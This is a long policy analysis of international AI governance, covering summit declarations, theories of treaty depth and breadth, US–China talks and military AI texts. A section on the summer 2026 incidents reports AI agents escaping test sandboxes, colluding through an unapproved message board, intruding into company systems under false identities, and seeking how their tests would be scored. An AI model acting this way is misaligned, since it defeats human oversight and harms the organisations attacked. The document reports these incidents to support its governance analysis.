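The leaked 30 January draft of the Paris declaration already contained the final paragraph on trust and safety, 11 days before Macron presented the €109 billion in investment pledges. The wording therefore did not weaken as the pledges became firmer, as it should have if investors' money had pushed safety out of the declaration. But Macron negotiated the Emirati investment personally, and such talks begin long before an announcement, so the French drafters may have had investors in mind from the beginning.

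The search for capital and the loss of interest in safety rules both look like results of a long-standing French wish to catch up, which predates the summit. Macron launched a national AI strategy in 2018, and the government committed about €1 billion to its next phase for 2022–25, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The government's plan of 6 February 2025, published before the leaders met, has a chapter on making the country more attractive to investors. France also raises money when it has no AI declaration to negotiate. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* reported that the €93 billion of June 2026 came from 71 projects announced at an ordinary business summit.

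The government acted on that wish more through announcements than through public spending. According to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a parliamentary question by the opposition member Valentin, France's national auditors found in November 2025 that the government had barely carried out some central parts of the strategy, including training. The strategy then had no coordinator for eight months. Because the president could announce €109 billion from other investors, he had less need to show what the state itself had achieved.

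A host government's wish for investment evidently does not rule out safety commitments. Britain also wanted foreign capital in 2023, but it kept the Bletchley summit's guest list small and its warning of catastrophic harm intact. Less than four weeks later, companies pledged £29.5 billion at a separate British investment summit. In November 2026, while Macron was still courting investors, France hosted the declaration in which developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models.

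Combining the two events still has drawbacks. After France had invited over a thousand people to hear about opportunity, spending the main session on how AI might escape human control would have been awkward. The pledges also gave Macron a success that did not depend on the declaration, so he had less reason to fight for a stronger text. These effects are hard to measure, but they could strengthen a host's existing preference for growth.

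Investment goals more plausibly displaced safety in the companies' commitments in New Delhi than in the declaration, where American objections are a better explanation. India was asking some of the same firms to invest and to accept voluntary commitments in the same week, so it had a reason to choose subjects they would not mind. It obtained promises about usage data and languages. Records of what India first proposed to the companies would show whether it had asked for more.

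## Signing, refusing and setting up rival forums

The United States and China have each signed some summit declarations but not others, and each now leads its own forum. Their leaders have also discussed AI directly since May 2026. Whether this weakens safety commitments depends partly on whether an agreement with more members has to require less of them, an old question in political science.

### Depth and breadth

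Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were replying to scholars who had found that states usually keep their international agreements, even without penalties, and had concluded that penalties matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states may comply so often because they mostly promise what they were going to do anyway, much as a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes by switching to easier music.

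Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper promises need stronger penalties. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100%, and both gain if both cut it. But each gains even more if it keeps its own tariff while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country suspends the treaty. Suspending it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent suspension can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

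A group of states can agree to more demanding commitments if it leaves out the states most likely to break them. Downs and colleagues suggest that this may be why many demanding agreements have few members, while large ones tend to be shallow, but they say they do not know whether the trade-off between size and depth is real.

The political scientist Arild Underdal reached a similar conclusion in 1980 with his "law of the least ambitious program". Under this law, if every state has to consent and each cares only about its own gains, they can agree only on measures "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". According to Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Underdal later limited this power of veto to states that an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, came into force even though the United States had rejected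 it.

The assumption that states care only about their own gains fits AI poorly. A government that fears a rival's success may reject a text that would help both countries, because it would help the rival more. In a race, the least enthusiastic party may therefore accept less than Underdal's law predicts.

Later researchers doubted that broader participation in an agreement has to reduce its depth. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. In a model that lets members set different policies, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, point out that depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the obligations are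 and whether anyone monitors them. Countries did not appear to avoid agreements with monitoring and enforcement, and they were more willing to join agreements that offered assistance.

Gilligan's result matters for AI because most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration build no frontier models. These countries would have given up nothing by endorsing a promise that developers' home governments would test such models before release, so the number of signatories is a weak excuse for leaving the promise out.

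### Who signed and who refused

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, the leaders' declaration was vaguer than the ministers' statement, even though it had far fewer endorsers, most of them Western according to CSIS. The summit therefore gives little support to the idea that small groups make deeper promises.

China endorsed neither text. The published lists don't show whether it refused, or whether the hosts ever asked it to join the leaders' declaration. Its absence may have made it easier for the ministers to agree, since they had almost as many countries as the Bletchley summit but agreed on more. That would fit Underdal's law, in which a group's membership matters rather than its size. But the ministers also had six more months of research and diplomacy to build on, so the comparison doesn't prove that China would have objected.

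The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, although it promised so little on safety that those commitments alone should not have deterred any government. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reports that JD Vance used his first foreign speech as vice president, in Paris, to attack what he called "excessive regulation" by the EU. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and reports that he put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. He said the EU's Digital Services Act pushed American companies into censorship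 and its data protection law harmed small firms. He also said the United States would work with partners, but on its own terms, and that it meant to keep its lead.

Vance was attacking binding European laws, while the proposed statement was voluntary and contained almost no safety commitments. He was competing with Europe over whose rules AI companies would follow, and endorsing a European host's text would have made his opposition to European rules less clear. If this is why the United States refused to sign, France could not have changed that decision by weakening the safety paragraph further.

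Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. Its government agreed with much of the statement but said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Future of Life Institute had also urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Underdal's law concerns the reluctant party, but a host that keeps cutting text to satisfy that party may also lose the governments that wanted more.

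British officials may not have given all their reasons for refusing to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI companies hoped that the refusal would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. Britain was also trying to stay on good terms with Washington while Trump imposed tariffs. Downing Street denied following the United States and said it had acted in the national interest.

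A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance or national security. Apparently the British government had either lowered its stated standard or cared more about American views than it admitted. Britain and the United States also signed together at Bletchley and Seoul, but their AI policies were similar then, so those cases provide little evidence of who followed whom.

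China signed the Paris statement and gave up almost nothing by doing so. The statement's emphasis on access to AI matched China's complaints about technology barriers, and signing made China look like the more cooperative of the two leading powers.

All three governments signed the declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, along with the rest of the G7. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "global governance of AI". This was consistent with the American signature, because the declaration is voluntary and creates no governing body. But according to Brookings, Kratsios also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national policy.

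Kratsios also promoted American technology to governments as a way to gain the "strategic autonomy" he said independent nations needed. Under the American export programme, countries could build their own AI services while keeping sensitive data at home. A new US Tech Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would help them use the technology. If many countries accept, the United States will gain influence over how they use AI without having agreed to any common rules.

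From Seoul to New Delhi, the declarations gained signatories but committed them to less, as the trade-off between breadth and depth predicts. But none of the declarations was deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues use. They called for little that governments were not already planning, so governments had little reason to cheat, and in the tariff model the temptation to cheat makes deep agreements hard. Underdal's later version explains the pattern better. France could publish a statement without the United States, but no group could effectively limit frontier AI without US participation.

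### Building another forum

A government that dislikes one forum can move the subject to another. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the United Nations and other existing bodies. A government can also create its own forum, where it chooses whom to invite and writes the first draft. It then loses less by refusing to sign elsewhere, because it can still point to the cooperation it leads.

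The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration about technology supply chains. After the second summit, in June 2026, the initiative had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. Sixteen months after refusing to sign the Paris statement, the American government had fairly broad support for a text of its own. It evidently objected to what the Paris statement said, and perhaps to who had written it, but not to joint statements in general.

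Pax Silica has some funding, which most declarations lack. In July 2026 the State Department invited applications for three projects, with funding of between $1 million and $50 million. The department wants a system that certifies where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. This is a trade measure rather than a safety commitment, but governments that keep good records of where chips go would find it easier to verify a limit on computing power if they ever agreed on one.

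Tanner and colleagues also summarise a July 2026 discussion among unnamed policy experts. Several questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no roadmap and its budget was small for its ambitions. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A government that wants this reassurance has a good reason to sign a pro-growth statement, whatever it thinks about safety.

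China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries agreed to found the organisation in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a partner that helps countries build their own AI rather than an exclusive club.

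The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary were also unimpressed by China's organisation. They thought it was for show, with no clear commitments, few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones. In their view, China had done more to help other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Even so, a permanent organisation could last longer than a series of summits that each new host redesigns. Its effect on safety will depend on what its members ask it to do, and so far Chinese officials have emphasised cooperation on innovation.

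The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. Participants discussed the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The United States took part only at working level. The EU's representative called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

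Some experts found the discussion at the United Nations, the broadest forum, too abstract, as would be expected if including more governments always made talks less substantive. Others considered it the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. The UN's scientific panel also gave every government the same evidence, although its chairs declined to recommend policies because they did not want to politicise its findings.

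The Dialogue's future is uncertain. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the scientific panel has a three-year mandate. The experts also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The second round did not take place after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump and Xi then met three times between May and November 2026. After each meeting, officials described more agreement on AI than they had put in writing.

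| Meeting in 2026 | In both governments' written results | Only said, or written by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Nothing on AI | Talk of guardrails; a plan for a government dialogue |
| Washington, 23–25 September | An AI dialogue; a communication channel for AI incidents | Agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | None reported | "Minimum guardrails"; humans' role in military decisions |

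On his way home from Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit does not mention AI, though it covers many other subjects, including 200 Boeing aircraft and poultry imports.

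Bessent had picked a subject on which the two countries' interests overlap. Neither wants criminals to use a frontier model to attack its banks, so each gains from keeping such models away from criminals even if the other does less. An agreement on this would need little enforcement, but it would hardly slow the race between the two governments.

Bessent said that the United States could hold these talks because "we are in the lead", which resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would let the country negotiate from strength. Bessent also wanted to build American best practices and values into AI models and spread them around the world. For him, talking about safety was partly a way to extend American leadership in setting standards.

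In September the Chinese and US governments both published written commitments for the first time that year. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures. However, each government published its own list, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

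The two lists already differ in their wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list still uses "AI". Readers who don't know Trump's usage might conclude that the American version of the incident channel covers only artificial superintelligence.

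A bigger problem is that neither government has made clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what it would have to tell the other. Berkowitz raises both questions. A government that reports an accident may also reveal how capable its country's AI models have become, and Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that this information could make a rival speed up. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that its own accident is not serious enough to report.

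The presidents also seem to see the danger differently. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report. In the game-theory models, such a difference makes restraint fragile. Regular talks could narrow it if officials brought evidence about accidents and tests.

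China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI just before Xi's visit. Underdal accepted that a reluctant party may change its position in return for benefits elsewhere, and these negotiators, unlike those at summits, could offer lower tariffs in return for a concession on AI. But they could also give up a safety measure to get a better trade deal.

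The September lists promised a further exchange by November. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Eight days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

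Those positions are closer than they sound, because Trump's rejection of global rules did not rule out an arrangement between the two countries, and Xi was asking for that kind of coordination rather than a world regulator. The presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Without a published text, it is hard to know what either government believes it has promised about guardrails.

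The United States and China competed over chips throughout. The United States tightened its export restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the dispute over AI chips as unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The meeting still went ahead, so rivalry over chips has not stopped the two governments from talking about safety, though there is no sign yet that these talks have made either of them compete less.

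### Do smaller groups go deeper?

Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary feared that Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization would reinforce the habit of seeing AI governance as a choice between two camps. They also thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Separate standards would weaken safety work, because neither country can rely on the other's results if they test for different things, and nobody can combine their incident reports to spot a common fault if they define incidents differently.

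Rival forums also make it easier for a government to avoid strict commitments, because it can join the one with the weakest requirements and still claim to be cooperating. Small ministries may not have enough qualified staff to follow more than one or two forums.

Small groups of governments have sometimes agreed on more than large ones. At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, G7 leaders promised coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and called for chatbots that adapt their language to children. Both points are more concrete than the security section of the New Delhi declaration. The stricter frontier AI texts of autumn 2026 also came from small groups.

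A group's membership matters more than its size, and the Seoul leaders' declaration shows that being small is not enough. Downs and colleagues suggested leaving out the states most likely to break the rules. This can work in trade because the remaining members still benefit from lower tariffs among themselves. It works much less well for frontier AI because the United States and China, which have the most to gain from ignoring a limit, also hold most of the world's computing power. A group without them can set high standards, but mainly for models built outside the group.

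Direct talks between the United States and China avoid this problem, and only two governments have to agree. So far, their written safety measures consist of a dialogue and an incident channel that neither government has defined. The ministers in Seoul were more specific about dangerous models, even though 27 countries had to accept their text. But no summit declaration created a direct line between Washington and Beijing for AI accidents, and such a line could be more useful in an emergency than a carefully worded statement.

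Governments could also combine the approaches. The United States and China could agree on strict tests for frontier models while a larger group endorses a text with lower requirements for countries without such models, as Gilligan's model allows. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary mentioned two narrow subjects where the two countries might start: responses to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and reports on AI risks to the financial system.

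Other governments would have reason to be uneasy about rules that the United States and China had settled in private. The two countries might choose limits that protect their lead, or guardrails so weak that they barely slow either country down. An accident could harm countries that had no part in the talks, and those countries would need a way to find out what had been agreed. They could ask at the United Nations if its members extend the Dialogue beyond May 2027.

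## How AI incidents brought stricter commitments back

The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 did not contain the word "risk". Over the next seven months, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies, so the loss of control that governments had worried about at Bletchley was no longer hypothetical. At the end of those seven months, leaders and ministers from 20 countries called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international institution to oversee it.

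### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face (Cameron, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, 2026). In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes a second series of incidents, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code under false identities. Barrot writes that the OpenAI agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR thinks they were mainly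 trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

For weeks before the break-in, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). The company later called the break-in a "warning shot" to the world, Muncaster reported in *OpenAI* (2026). Barrot points out that both developers had already promised to make their models more secure, and that governments would be naive to think they had heard about every incident.

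### How an accident changes a government's choice

In the two-state example from game theory, an accident mainly changes a government's estimate of how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning would be good. If it believes a state that races and wins has a 5% chance of causing one, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If an accident leads it to raise that estimate to 15%, it does better by pausing, as long as it thinks its rival is at least 26% likely to pause too. For this government, the race has changed from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which a rival's promise can affect what it does.

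A public accident has another advantage over a private warning, because each government knows that its rivals saw it too. Each then has some reason to expect the others to be more careful, as the American and Soviet governments had after the Cuban missile crisis. Most safety commitments are much milder than a pause, so a smaller scare might persuade a government to make them.

An accident can also make a race worse. Any intelligence agency would like to use agents that can break into a company on their own, so a government might conclude that winning the race is more valuable than it had thought. The break-in at Hugging Face was evidence of both danger and capability, and game theory can't predict which a president will find more striking.

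### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders who signed the Call on 21 September 2026 referred directly to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real systems. In the text published by the President of Finland, they make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
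2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. United Nations members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The proposed institution goes further than anything in the earlier summit declarations, but the leaders only asked other governments to explore it. They also revived the idea of thresholds, which governments had dropped after the Seoul summit, but did not suggest where to set them.

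The word "mandatory" is ambiguous. The leaders addressed this demand to companies rather than to their own parliaments, and none promised to pass a law. A company could argue that it had met the demand by requiring its own staff to run tests, even if no regulator could punish it for skipping them.

At launch, the signatories came from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

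The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. France's absence was surprising because the country was about to chair a United Nations Security Council meeting on the same subject, and *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* in Le Monde Informatique mentioned it in the headline. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The French and British governments may have preferred to lead their own initiatives, in which case they were still competing, but over who would write the rules.

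### The Security Council meeting

Barrot says France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September because of the summer's incidents. The Council heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring developers to share the full records of what their agents do.

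The United States and China were less receptive. In ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or constrain it with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, which Chinese developers are known for.

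President Trump had explained the American position to the General Assembly the day before. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He added, "We're leading now over China by a lot", and promised to keep it that way. This is very direct evidence of competition, since he gave the American lead as a reason to carry on two months after the break-in, which began in the United States.

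The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the meeting could pressure them but not oblige them to do anything.

### The White House Accord

Six days later, Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company's main commitments were to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

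These steps are voluntary, although Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to watch over it. He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Companies that compete for the same customers have a motive to expose each other's failures, but their shared interest in avoiding regulation gives them a reason to keep quiet. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

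A promise of outside audits is more concrete than what most governments have promised in summit declarations. But under the accord, each company designs its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they work. A company could pass the audit and still release a model that another company would consider too dangerous.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House called the meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, five weeks before the midterm elections, when data centres already faced opposition from voters of both parties. Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. Voters' fears therefore explain the accord better than any change in his view of the risk, and an accident can evidently move a government that doesn't believe in the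 danger if enough of its voters do.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced a declaration, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents under a different name. It credits the Call for Control with helping to lay the groundwork, even though France had not signed that earlier call at launch.

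This declaration uses much firmer wording than earlier ones. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories "commit" or "are committed" nine times, always on matters of safety, whereas ministers in Seoul never used "committed" about safety. The table shows what the signatories promised and how they qualified it.

| Subject | Promise | Who makes it | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
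| Shared evaluation | Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management; publish findings in a standard format | All signatories | "building on existing frameworks"; only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | Ensure strict compliance throughout a model's life | All signatories | Standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" |
| Outside testing | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Developers | "where appropriate"; "proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
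| Shutdown | Build fail-safe mechanisms that work during training and internal use too | Developers | "within their control"; restrictions and pauses also count |
| Incident warnings | Share information, report incidents and give early warning | All signatories | They "recognize the value" of better reporting, and of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Offer secure, confidential channels without fear of retaliation | Governments | Concerns about "systemic risks", raised "on reasonable grounds" |

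Developers attached four qualifiers to their promise on outside testing. The last, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", would let a company keep the promise by doing what it already does. The Call for Control had demanded mandatory testing, but no companies signed it. In Paris, the companies that would be tested were signatories, and the demand became much softer.

The shutdown promise has fewer qualifiers. "Within their control" is a reasonable limit, since a developer cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The developers didn't agree on when to use the shutdown mechanism, which is a bigger weakness. One might stop training as soon as a model tries to escape from a test, while another might note the attempt and carry on.

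Under the promise on warnings, the signatories would share both incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm". OpenAI missed such signals before July, so the signatories had identified a real gap, but they went no further than recognising the value of closing it.

The promise to whistleblowers is the clearest one that governments made about their own actions. It would probably have more effect if the United States had signed, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and a foreign government can do little to protect an employee in San Francisco from being sued or dismissed.

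### Who signed in Paris

The Dutch government lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists six countries and ten companies. Compared with the Dutch list, it leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

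According to the Canadian page, the declaration remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch page is dated a day later, so the three extra governments probably joined late. Neither page explains what happened to Sakana AI. Canada also lists four research and civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation led by Yoshua Bengio.

The official copies also differ by one important word. In the French and Dutch versions, participants call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft.

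Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, although both had joined the White House Accord. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts.

### Whether the Paris text has teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that there are no shared risk limits. Without them, each developer still decides how much danger is acceptable. Competition does the most harm here because a company that sets a strict limit has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

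The declaration also has no deadlines, so nobody can show that the Paris signatories are late with their common evaluation framework. The ministers in Seoul set a deadline for risk thresholds, and the next summit passed without any thresholds. The deadline didn't make governments keep their promise, but it let everyone see that they had failed.

Macron defended the result by saying everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and more responsibility for developers. This overstates the text, in which developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and signatories publish only non-sensitive findings. The United States also did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

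A more convincing defence is that strict limits take time. It would have been remarkable to settle them within four months of the break-in, with several of the developers at the table. Barrot similarly called the Security Council meeting the first step in a regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible". His point about time is fair, but it is hard to believe the effort is irreversible after governments retreated so far between Bletchley and New Delhi.

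Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot compel them to do so, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

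### Did the incidents overcome competition?

These events could mean that a serious enough scare makes governments put safety ahead of their rivalry, or that it has this effect only on governments that are not leading the race.

The two Paris declarations provide some evidence for the first reading. France hosted both, Macron was president both times, and the United States signed neither. Yet in February 2025 the only risks the signatories mentioned were to the integrity of information, while in November 2026 they wrote about loss of control and shutting models down during training. The absence of the United States therefore can't by itself explain the stricter text. France was also still competing, since Macron was seeking investment and Mistral was one of the signatories.

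Britain also changed its position, signing without the United States after both had refused to sign in February 2025. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI executives were warning governments not to leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right".

The comparison is limited because far more countries signed in 2025, and a small group may find it easier to agree on demanding language. The incidents also coincided with warnings from scientists and executives that AI was advancing too fast to manage. The leaders behind the Call for Control cited those warnings, which might have had some effect even without the break-in.

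The signatures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the governments that signed have no company at the frontier and so had little competitive interest for the scare to overcome. They would suffer from an accident but have little chance of winning the race, so they had good reason to favour restraint before July 2026, and they lose little by demanding tests of American models.

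For the leading governments, the second reading fits better, though not perfectly. The United States responded to public fear with a domestic accord that leaves its companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. That September, it also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both steps deal with accidents without giving up any of the American lead, and Trump refused global rules partly to protect that lead.

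The companies behaved similarly. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make its models safe, and Altman denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from doing the same. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The companies may have judged those models safe, but outsiders had no agreed limit to check them against.

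Burnham's plan for the G20 in 2027 will be a harder test of whether fear of another accident can outweigh competition. The United States and China are both members, so Britain cannot get a strong text there by leaving them out.

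## Declarations on military AI

A footnote in the Council of the European Union's copy of the February 2025 Paris statement limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. Governments discuss military uses of AI in separate forums, where they have taken up subjects that the civil declarations leave out, such as human control of nuclear weapons.

Secrecy is one reason for the separation. A government can let outsiders test a chatbot but has no incentive to share its military data with them, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore. Another reason is that armies already have to follow international humanitarian law, which limits how they may fight. Rivalry is a third. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023)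 reported that the United States and other powerful countries were reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI because they feared a disadvantage. A host that leaves armies out of a declaration avoids an argument that could stop some governments from signing.

Excluding military uses from the declarations made at civil summits leaves a large gap, because the same model can write code for a bank and sort targets for an air force. An air force could use a model in ways that its government would consider unsafe in a civil product without breaking any promise the government made at those summits.

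### Three summits and an American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced three texts. The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first of these summits and revised it later that year. None of these four documents is legally binding.

| Text | What it asks of governments | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
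|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Keep humans accountable; write national strategies; share lessons | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, February and November 2023 | Carry out ten measures, including testing and ways to deactivate systems | 54 by March 2024 | Led it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
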